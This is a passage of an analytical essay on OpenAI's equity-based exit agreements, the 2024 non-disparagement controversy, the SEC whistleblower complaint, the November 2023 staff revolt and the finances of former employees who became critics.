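OpenAI could also redeem (buy back) a former employee's units at "Fair Market Value." A forced sale could have badly hurt the former employee even at an honest price, far above the $0 that some had feared. A former employee forced to sell $1 million in units at the $86 billion valuation of early 2024 would have owed tax on the sale immediately and missed the units' growth to about $9.9 million, before dilution, by March 2026.

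OpenAI did not have to give a reason for redeeming units, so a critic who lost units this way would have struggled to prove that it was punishment. Vox also found clauses that let the company cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

### The disclosures of May 2024

Kelsey Piper published her first article on the agreements in Vox on May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned. A few former employees had refused to sign or had challenged the terms, which helped bring the agreements to light. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change from the policy they knew. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

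Altman apologized on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

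On May 22 Vox published a set of company documents that made these explanations harder to accept.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it allowed or required |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Sam Altman | Cancellation of units without a release; company control over who could sell |
| Letter to a departing employee, 2024 | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, head of personnel | A signed release within 60 days to keep vested units |
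| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy |

Altman said he was unaware of a provision on cancelling equity, but the Aestas agreement he signed contained one. His signature does not prove that he knew about the threat, since chief executives sign many long agreements prepared by lawyers, and this one does not mention disparagement. But Mowshowitz quotes another critic, who argues that Altman could hardly have believed that departing staff were all giving up their right to criticize OpenAI and getting nothing in return.

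The evidence against Kwon's account is stronger. He signed as general counsel, and the letter stated the threat in one plain sentence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's timeline says the company noticed the problem in February 2024, yet Lightcap signed an exit agreement with the same terms on April 29. Whatever Altman knew, company representatives used the threat in emails that spring to get signatures. After one employee brought in a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat but did not drop it.

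OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity, but this is weak evidence of how well the threat worked. The company may never have intended to carry out the threat, or nearly everyone may have signed and stayed quiet, leaving almost nobody to punish.

### What OpenAI changed

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released most past staff from their non-disparagement promises. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Mowshowitz quotes a CNBC report that the company would also stop enforcing non-solicitation terms, which restrict former staff from recruiting old colleagues.

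OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement promises except where the promise was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Someone usually needs a lawyer and some bargaining power to get a mutual agreement, so these agreements are probably most common among senior people, who may also know the most. OpenAI could have offered to end both promises, though it would have been odd to release the employee while remaining bound itself. It has not published how many people are still covered.

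The secrecy made even the ordinary releases hard to check. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay, noted that few people had publicly confirmed they were free to speak.

 

The title of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* refers to a method internet companies have used to signal that they have received secret government orders. A company posts a notice that it has never received such an order, then removes the notice if one arrives. Former employees could similarly post that no secret agreement binds them, and readers could draw conclusions about those who did not. But some people who were free to speak may not have wanted to post anything, so a missing notice is weak evidence of an agreement.

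Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's message was legally binding, because former staff had given nothing in return for it and the company said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old terms. His second reason is stronger. California law, which governed the exit agreement, lets a creditor release someone from an obligation in writing without receiving anything in return, but a statement of intent is not clearly a release. Even so, OpenAI would have found it very hard to persuade an arbitrator to punish someone for relying on its public promise.

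### The powers that remained

Newsio described a June 2024 document on tender offers that left some of OpenAI's powers over equity in place. The table combines the document's terms with the promises made in May.

| Power | OpenAI's position after June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if a departing employee does not sign | Promised not to use it |
| Redeem a former employee's interest at fair market value | Promised not to enforce it and to revise the documents |
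| Exclude someone from a tender offer | No reported promise never to exclude an individual |
| Put current staff first when too many people want to sell | Kept |
| Refuse consent to a private sale | No reported change |

In a US Senate (2024) letter of July 22, five senators asked Altman to give up any power to penalize employees who raised concerns in public, including the power to stop them from selling equity in tender offers. Kwon replied that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address the senators' request.

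Openly excluding a critic from a share sale would have badly embarrassed OpenAI after Altman's apology, so the risk to any one critic was probably small by then. But OpenAI could easily have promised not to do it, and without a clear promise, cautious former employees still had a reason to stay quiet until they had sold.

The October 2025 recapitalization replaced the units with stock, so the Aestas rules on cancelling and redeeming units no longer had any units to apply to. OpenAI could have written similar terms into the new stock agreements, because Delaware law lets a company restrict share transfers and reserve a right to buy shares back. The wording of individual grants remains private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

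OpenAI kept practical control over large share sales after the recapitalization. It was the buyer in the August 2026 sale that CTech reported, which gives former employees who criticize the company particular reason to worry about being left out. However, nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI excluded anyone for what they had said.

### Limits in contract and employment law

No court is known to have ruled on the terms before OpenAI abandoned them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Her comment doesn't settle whether the threat was illegal. Different parts of the agreement had different weaknesses.

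The exit agreement was weak partly because contract law generally requires each side to give something of value. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a forum post from the time of the dispute, argued that OpenAI could not impose new terms without offering new benefits. Employees had already agreed to sign a release of claims to keep their units. They should have received something more for also giving up the right to criticize OpenAI, but the exit agreement offered them only the same units.

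The post acknowledged that this argument might fail if the original contract defined "general release" more broadly, or if OpenAI offered a small extra benefit. A mutual non-disparagement promise could be such a benefit. OpenAI may therefore have the best chance of enforcing the agreements it excluded from its reversal.

Since 2022, California law has also generally barred separation agreements from preventing former employees from disclosing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. The secrecy clause in OpenAI's agreement specifically exempted sexual harassment and abuse, a much narrower category. The same statute requires employers to give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's deadline of seven calendar days, which normally include exactly five business days, was about as short as the law allowed.

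The seven-day deadline was too short for some employees under federal law, which gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider giving up claims of age discrimination. If OpenAI held an older employee to that deadline, the employee's release of age discrimination claims would have been invalid.

California also forbids employers to demand a release in exchange for wages that are already due. If vested PPUs counted as wages, OpenAI's demand for a release would probably have been illegal. But the units were claims on profits that might never exist, and OpenAI could argue that staff had accepted the release as a condition of the grant from the start. An employee would have had to take that question to arbitration and might have lost.

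National labor law offered another possible defense. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered furloughed workers severance agreements with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. The board held that just offering such terms could break the law, but an appeals court later upheld the result on narrower grounds. Managers and supervisors do not have these protections. OpenAI's agreement included an exception for labor rights, but employees could use it only if they knew what those rights were.

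None of these rules gave former staff a general right to criticize a technology company. They had several protections if they believed OpenAI was breaking the law, but far fewer if they thought it was building a dangerous system legally. Lawmakers later tried to narrow this gap with whistleblower laws.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers followed up with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair on July 1. The Washington Post obtained the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office and published the allegations in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

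The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists four alleged violations. The allegations concern OpenAI's employment and severance agreements as a group, so we can only partly check them against the 2024 exit agreement.

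| Allegation | What the 2024 exit agreement contained |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clause did not exempt reports to the SEC | No mention of the SEC in that clause, but another paragraph let employees give information to any federal agency |
| Staff needed OpenAI's consent to give confidential information to the authorities | A requirement for written consent to disclose company information, with the same general exception for agencies elsewhere |
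| Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret | Lifelong secrecy, with limited exceptions |
| Staff had to give up whistleblower awards | A waiver of money from claims that an agency pursued on the employee's behalf |

The exception for government agencies weakens the first two allegations, at least for this document. An employee without a lawyer might still have thought they needed permission to speak to one, because the exception appeared in a paragraph about lawsuits, far from the clauses on secrecy and criticism.

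The allegation about awards is stronger. In larger cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, which can partly make up for a lost career or lost equity. The SEC has penalized wording similar to OpenAI's. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over agreements that let former staff take part in investigations but made them give up any resulting award, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). OpenAI could still argue that an award for a tip is not money from a claim pursued on the employee's behalf.

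OpenAI told The Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Removing those terms would not necessarily have protected the company from the SEC. In 2015, in its first case under its whistleblower protection rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000, even though KBR had agreed to change its wording and the agency knew of no employee whom the agreement had stopped from reporting to it. By that standard, OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled equity was no defense either.

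Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) described the complaint as covering concerns that staff wanted to share with both the public and officials. The SEC rule is narrower because it protects people who report possible securities violations to the agency. It would not usually help someone who told a newspaper that a model was unsafe.

On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements, the number of employees who had sought permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and details of any SEC investigations. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had said the SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements since then.

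Even a successful case might have cost OpenAI very little. Foot Locker paid $148,000 for 148 agreements, or $1,000 each. At that rate, a company with 500 such agreements would pay $500,000, about a third of what OpenAI's average employee received in stock-based pay in 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that the Foot Locker penalty was well below many earlier ones, and J.P. Morgan was fined $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients. Chris Baker, a lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality rules, told The Washington Post that employers had learned that leaks can cost them far more than litigation, "so they are willing to take the risk."

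## Did money drive the staff revolt of November 2023?

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days. Many employees had a strong financial reason to support Altman, because they were about to sell equity at a very high price and his firing put that sale at risk. But the sale alone cannot explain the revolt, because nearly half the staff had joined too recently to have anything to sell.

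### Five days and a growing list of names

The board announced on Friday, November 17, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him, The Information reported. On Saturday night most employees publicly supported the two men, many by posting heart emojis, in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts." The board then appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

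The staff letter appeared on Monday, November 20. Reported signature counts differ, mostly because the list kept growing. More than 500 people had signed by late morning in New York, according to Shontell (2023) in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*. That evening, Jones (2023) reported more than 700 in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. The often-quoted figure of 738 also comes from Monday's reports, and Axios gave 745 on Tuesday. The highest count, from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), is 747 of 770 staff, or 97%, by the end of Monday.

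The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and told them that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to move, according to Dawn's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten exodus in support of ex-CEO*. Microsoft also said it would match their pay, which made their threat to leave more believable. Fortune (2023) concluded that the danger of losing so many people finally ended the crisis.

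### The money at stake

The pending sale, led by Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in that spring's sale. The investors expected to close the deal as early as December. By the day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to fail or go ahead at a lower price. That night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, when both men appeared to be joining Microsoft, Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

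Thrive may have explicitly tied its investment to Altman's return. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*, the firm put the investment on hold and signaled that it would go ahead only if he came back. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, a newsletter article by ope1, argues that this gave employees with vested equity a financial incentive to support him. Employees who didn't know Thrive's position could still have worked this out, because reporters had been writing about the threat to the sale since Saturday.

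Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion in equity, and possibly more. OpenAI gave employees an extra month, until January 5, 2024, to decide whether to sell, according to HRKatha. The sale went ahead early that year at the original valuation, so the crisis delayed it but did not lower the price.

Employees could have lost much more. Units worth $1 million at the sale price would have been worth about $330,000 if the price had fallen back to its spring level, and perhaps nothing if most of the staff had left. No reliable figure exists for what a typical employee stood to lose. Dividing $1 billion equally among 770 people gives $1.3 million each, but that is a poor estimate because former employees also planned to sell and many current employees could not.

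Investors had even more to lose, and they may have helped organize the revolt. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff petition demanding Altman's return. Even if it did, that would not explain why employees signed.

Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, says in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that employees wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit." She says the nonprofit's original employees had moved to the for-profit company, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit. Her argument does not depend on the pending sale, since a new employee with four years of vesting ahead would also have lost a great deal if OpenAI had collapsed.

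### Other reasons to sign

Some employees were plainly loyal to Altman. The senior people who resigned on Friday put their unvested units at risk and made the sale less likely to go ahead, so it is unlikely that they were trying to protect their money. They may have hoped to force the board to change its mind, but they could not have been sure that would work. Most of their colleagues backed Altman publicly on Saturday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job.

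The board also handled the dismissal badly. The signatories complained that its members had provided no evidence for their allegations, according to PYMNTS. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, did not give examples until May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Employees had to decide whether to sign without hearing any of this. Even someone with no equity might have refused to work for directors who dismissed the chief executive and would not say why.

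The directors' statements may have made things worse. In a 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, who was then on the board, recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The employees' equity papers had put the mission ahead of their returns, so she was applying a principle they had accepted. But few people want to hear that their employer's destruction might be acceptable, and employees who believed in OpenAI's research had as much reason to object as those who were thinking about their units.

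Sutskever is the most puzzling signatory. He had spent a year gathering evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he voted for the dismissal. Three days later he signed the letter against it. He testified in May 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

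Saving the company also protected Sutskever's own large stake, though he said in the deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. His earlier vote to dismiss a popular chief executive weeks before a share sale gives this some support, because someone mainly interested in his equity would have been unlikely to take that risk. But he also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If that is true, he may not have thought he was risking much.

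Toner believes that fear played a large part. She said that staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics, and that those with bad experiences found it very hard to speak up when colleagues began calling for his return. She also said that people inside the company heard they had only two options, to bring Altman back with a board of his choosing or to see OpenAI destroyed. He instead returned under a compromise board. She thought that some employees went along because they were about to make a lot of money in the tender offer, and others because they loved their team, needed their job or cared about their work.

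Toner had lost her board seat over the affair, so she had a reason to prefer explanations in which staff acted from fear or greed rather than from a low opinion of the board. Her account is more believable because it also includes motives that reflect well on the employees.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and one of the few people known not to have signed, supports part of what she says. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner recalled pressure to sign. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. Mowshowitz adds that a large share of those who did not sign had left OpenAI six months later, and suspects that many signatories had feared what would happen if they refused. The departures are weak evidence of retaliation, since people who disagreed with the company's direction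 were more likely to leave anyway. The departures also came too late to have influenced anyone's decision to sign in November.

### Testing the explanations

If employees signed mainly to save the share sale, those who could sell should have signed much more often than those who could not. OpenAI had about 400 employees when it completed its previous staff sale in the first half of 2023, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. By November it had about 770, so at least 370 had been there for less than a year. Under the standard vesting schedule, they had nothing to sell to Thrive yet.

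No published count of signatures separates new staff from old, but the total is high enough to set a limit. Even if all 23 people who did not sign were recent hires, 347 of the 370 did sign, or 94%. If all 23 were longer-serving employees instead, about 94% of that group signed. The two groups therefore behaved almost identically, although only one of them could expect cash from the sale. (The headcounts are rounded, but small errors would not change the result much.)

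The other explanations are harder to test:

| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the pending sale | Long-serving staff sign much more often than recent hires | At least about 94% of each group signed |
| The value of all equity, including unvested units | Almost everyone signs | Almost everyone signed |
| Loyalty to Altman | Support appears before the letter | Most staff backed him on Saturday night |
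| Anger at the board's silence | Support falls if the board explains itself | The board gave no detailed explanation |
| Pressure or fear | Fewer people support him in a secret ballot | Nobody held a secret ballot |
| Wish to keep the company together | Support grows as collapse becomes more likely | The letter came after Microsoft hired Altman |

Only the first explanation has a problem, and only as an account of the whole revolt. The sale may still have persuaded some eligible employees to sign. If 500 people had signed out of loyalty or anger and another 247 only to protect their money, the final list would look the same. Because 97% of the staff signed, there is too little variation to show why any one of them did.

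The order of the signatures might reveal more. Matching the early names to hiring dates could show whether people with more vested equity signed first, but no one appears to have done this. The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because long-serving employees had also known Altman longer and were more likely to be managers. If they signed first, that could reflect money, loyalty or a sense of responsibility for their teams. Former employees would make a better comparison, because some of them wanted to sell in the same offer but had no job at OpenAI to protect. No one seems to have surveyed their opinions either.

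Several of the motives also strengthened one another. If 50 people had left for Microsoft, OpenAI would probably have survived and its units would have kept much of their value. But anyone who stayed after 700 had left would have owned units in a nearly empty company. Each new signature therefore gave the next person a stronger financial reason to sign and made refusing more conspicuous. Employees who cared only about the mission had a similar reason to sign, since most of OpenAI's research talent would have been at Microsoft.

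Money may have mattered most because it left almost no employee with a financial reason to stay out of the revolt. A new employee could expect matching pay at Microsoft if the threat to leave failed, and valuable units at OpenAI if it succeeded. An employee with a large vested holding had much more to lose if everyone left, but could best protect that holding by helping to make the threat convincing. Chan Loui is right that neither had anything to gain financially by supporting the board, but having a financial interest in the outcome doesn't prove that the interest was decisive.

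### The power of staff who hold equity

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees. The employees' power came from their skills, which Microsoft and others badly wanted. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly asked them to send him their résumés. Their equity units gave them no say over the board, but did give hundreds of people who might have disagreed about safety or strategy a common interest in OpenAI's survival.

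Later critics could not easily use the same power. Someone who wants OpenAI to delay a profitable model is asking colleagues to risk lowering the value of their holdings. In November 2023, employees could defend their boss, their team and their savings by signing one letter. A petition for a slower or less profitable company would put at least one of those interests in conflict with the others, so it would probably attract far fewer names even if many employees privately agreed.

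If the directors had waited until the sale closed, long-serving staff would have had some of their money and one less reason to fight. But waiting several weeks would have made a leak more likely, and Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he suspected something. Waiting also would not have won over the recent hires, who had no part in the sale and signed anyway.

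The directors might have gained more by showing employees their evidence. Sutskever's memo about Altman included screenshots, but staff did not see it that weekend. Critics of the later restructuring appealed to state attorneys general, who could act without employees' support.

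## Why did some critics act against their own financial interest?

Almost everyone who held OpenAI equity had a financial reason to want the company to grow and the conversion to succeed. A few former employees criticized it anyway. One of them, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticize it. Others risked much less, and some may have risked nothing. The strength of a critic's sacrifice as evidence of their motives depends on what they stood to lose and how likely they were to lose it.

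### Four kinds of cost

The harshest cost was losing all their vested units, which OpenAI threatened until May 2024 to take from departing employees who refused to sign its exit agreement. Whether employees would lose the units depended only on whether they chose to sign.

A critic who kept their units could still lose access to share sales and have to wait years for the money. Selling privately was risky, because OpenAI warns that unapproved sales break its transfer restrictions and may invalidate the equity.

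Critics could also lower the value of units they still held, but this cost is easy to overestimate. Suppose a former employee has $1 million in units, and a campaign against the conversion would cut their value by 30%, or $300,000, if it succeeded. If the employee's signature raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, signing costs them $3,000 on average. The rest of the risk to their units is the same whether or not they sign.

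Harm to a critic's career is the hardest cost to measure, because employers rarely explain why they did not hire someone, but it could also be the largest. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so a researcher who could no longer get a job at a leading AI company might lose more in two years than Kokotajlo put at risk.

| Critic | Action | Main financial cost |
|---|---|---|
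| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI researcher | Refused to sign the exit agreement, 2024 | Forfeiting vested units |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI safety researcher | Reportedly refused a similar agreement, 2024 | Losing equity that OpenAI offered him for signing |
| Todor Markov, former OpenAI researcher | Signed a court brief, 2025 | Lower value of units he held |
| Sixteen other former employees, including Kokotajlo | Signed the brief, an open letter or both, 2025 | Lower value of any units they still held |
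| Ho, former OpenAI researcher | Called AI companies overvalued, 2026 | Lower value of shares he could not yet sell |
| Jacob Coxon, former OpenAI employee | Quit Anthropic with a public warning, 2026 | Losing unvested Anthropic equity; lower value of his OpenAI equity |

All of them took some risk with their careers. Those who still held OpenAI equity also risked exclusion from later sales.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

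Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. According to a *New York Times* story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he came to believe there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety." He said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

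Kokotajlo then refused to sign the exit agreement. He valued his vested units at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put them at about $2 million. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, he wrote that the equity had probably been at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he confirmed that the family had given up $85 for every $15 it kept. Based on the $1.7 million figure, this implies that they expected to be left with about $300,000.

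The $1.7 million includes only what Kokotajlo stood to lose by refusing to promise silence. After two years at the company, he would also have had unvested units, but he would have lost those by resigning even if he had signed everything.

He wrote in the same discussion that he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI in the future but was not sure what he would want to say. His refusal left him free to give his opinion of the company but not to reveal its secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

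Kokotajlo later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he and his wife had discussed whether to sign, consulted friends and taken legal advice. A strong argument for signing was that he could criticize OpenAI anyway, because the company would not dare to sue him or take his equity. He thought many colleagues had probably accepted this argument. Signing would have let him keep the money at first, but he would have broken a contract whenever he criticized the company.

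Kokotajlo seems to have taken the threat seriously, though Patel suggested that in hindsight it can look like a bluff. In the online discussion, Kokotajlo called the units equity he "gave up," and he told Patel that he was very afraid, especially of breaking the law by accident. He had expected a small news story and some sympathy from people worried about AI safety, not an uproar that would force OpenAI to change its policy.

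He confirmed in May 2024, after OpenAI backed down, that he had kept his equity. His refusal therefore cost him nothing, though he could not have known that at the time. Units worth $1.7 million at the $86 billion valuation of early 2024 would have been worth about $25 million at the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, before dilution.

Aschenbrenner may actually have lost money. Kokotajlo told Patel that, as he understood it, Aschenbrenner had no vested equity because he had worked at OpenAI for less than a year, and that he refused the company's offer to let some of it vest if he signed. Kokotajlo suggested checking this with Aschenbrenner. If this account is right, OpenAI was offering him equity he had not yet earned, which would have put the company in a stronger legal position and given it less reason to back down.

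### The signers of April 2025

On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief supporting his arguments against the conversion. Less than two weeks later, ten former employees signed *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter to the attorneys general. Five people (Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry) signed both, so 17 former employees took part in all.

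The letter lists each former employee's years at OpenAI but not what they owned. We can use the dates to estimate how much of a first equity grant each person could have earned under the standard four-year schedule, assuming they received it when they joined or when OpenAI created the units in March 2019.

| Signer of the letter | Years at OpenAI | Share of a first grant that could have vested |
|---|---|---|
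| Page Hedley | 2017–2018 | None, because he left before units existed |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2018–2020 | Up to about 44% |
| Jacob Hilton | 2018–2023 | All or nearly all |
| Ryan Lowe, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry | 2019–2024 | All |
| Steven Adler | 2020–2024 | At least 75% |
| Scott Aaronson, Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022–2024 | 25% to 75% |
| Anish Tondwalkar | 2023–2024 | Up to 50% |

These figures show what people could have earned, not what they still held in April 2025. Some may have sold their units or given them away, and others may have had individual terms. Hedley almost certainly had no equity to lose, but the longest-serving signers could have been rich if they had kept all of theirs.

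The twelve who signed the brief did not mention money when they described their interest in the case. They told the court that the case raised fundamental questions about a mission and structure they had helped to shape, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*.

Markov was more open about his finances when a journalist contacted him. "I actually stand to lose a lot of money if Elon's lawsuit is successful," he said, explaining that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

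It is a little surprising that more signers did not say the same, because critics are more persuasive when they would lose money if they succeeded. Some may have had no financial stake left, and others probably considered their savings private. In the letter, the signers asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI's directors had conflicts of interest or would receive equity. The directors had more reason than the signers to disclose their holdings because they would vote on the conversion, but disclosures from both groups would have been useful to the letter's readers.

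If the letter and the brief had succeeded, any signer who still held units would probably have been poorer. The letter asked for the profit cap to stay, which would have hurt people with old grants and low caps most. The brief focused on the nonprofit's control. If Musk had blocked the restructuring, OpenAI could have lost SoftBank's conditional investment, and the price of everyone's equity might have fallen.

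The nonprofit kept control, as the signers wanted, but the cap they had asked to keep was removed, which may have made some of them richer. Units worth $1 million at the $300 billion valuation of April 2025 would have been worth about $2.8 million by March 2026, before dilution, though much of that gain came from OpenAI's growth. In September 2026, after the valuation had risen, Not For Private Gain still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public." The campaign's consistency is weak evidence about the former employees' motives, because many of its supporters were professors and nonprofit leaders who had never worked at OpenAI.

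Signing the brief was also unlikely to cost anyone much by lowering the share price. The judge refused to accept it because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions. Markov's statement is good evidence that he was not backing the lawsuit to raise the value of his OpenAI units, but it does not show that he sacrificed as much as Kokotajlo did.

### Critics who could not sell

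In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly advised his old colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. He thought the leading AI companies were overvalued and that a fall of 50% was more plausible than a doubling after a stock market listing. Ho could not follow this advice himself. He told Fortune (2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares, which he could not sell until OpenAI went public and the lock-up ended. A 50% fall would have cost him about $350,000. His complaint was about the price of the shares, so staff could agree with it without thinking that OpenAI was doing anything wrong.

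Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and resigned after four months, warning publicly that AI might cause human extinction. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his Anthropic equity would have started to vest after six months, and that he therefore had nothing more to gain from raising the company's valuation. He would have received his first shares around the time of Anthropic's record stock market listing in November.

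Coxon lost those shares by resigning, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. He could have stayed two more months and then published the same warning. His decision not to wait suggests that he felt some urgency or could not bear to go on doing the work.

He still held OpenAI equity, and a warning about the whole industry could only lower its value. The warning may also have delayed his chance to sell, since his resignation was apparently the one Altman cited when he postponed OpenAI's listing.

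### The reasons critics gave

Many of the signers had joined OpenAI partly because of its nonprofit mission, and they felt the company was breaking a promise to them. In their brief, they argued that the conversion would betray employees who had relied on OpenAI's commitments. According to The Decoder, they believed the nonprofit structure had been essential for attracting people who cared about safety. For such people, the mission was part of the reward for their work, so a change that raised the value of their equity could still leave them worse off by their own standards.

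This reason fits the group well, since most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy. It also makes them unusual, because someone who had joined mainly for the research or the pay would have lost much less when the mission changed.

Fear of catastrophe was another motive. Nolan (2025) reported that Adler had called the race to build AGI a risky gamble. Kokotajlo connected this fear to money. He told Patel that he expected some kind of transformation by superintelligent AI, probably by the end of the decade, and had asked himself what he would rather have when it was over. Savings would be of little use if most people died, and an extra $1.7 million would matter less if AI made everyone rich.

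But the same forecast could be a reason to keep the equity. If AGI arrives soon, OpenAI might become enormously valuable, and the owner of even a small stake could then give away a fortune. A commenter in the online discussion asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done with the money. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. His forecast made the money less important to his family, but it does not by itself explain why he valued speaking so highly.

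Loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders helps explain why some critics acted against their financial interest. Kokotajlo had watched the company's safety procedures and concluded that they rarely slowed anything down. Markov said in a declaration filed with the brief that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov also called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people without restraining the company. Employees worried about AI have more reason to go to the public or the courts when they no longer trust the company's leaders enough to raise concerns privately.

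Some critics also felt they had enough money. Kokotajlo told Patel that his family was not poor and that the equity made basically no difference to its standard of living. He had his units back by then, which may have made the decision look easier, but he had also written "we are doing fine" when he thought he had lost them.

Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to a person. On that assumption, going from $300,000 to $2 million is worth 2.7 doublings. The same $1.7 million gain is worth only about 0.13 of a doubling to someone who already has $18.3 million, or roughly a twentieth as much. Kokotajlo may have needed little, but he was not so rich that the loss would have been trivial.

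### Earlier share sales

Earlier sales of their units may have made it easier for other critics to speak. OpenAI had organized several rounds of sales by April 2025, and an employee who joined in 2019 could have sold millions of dollars' worth before signing anything.

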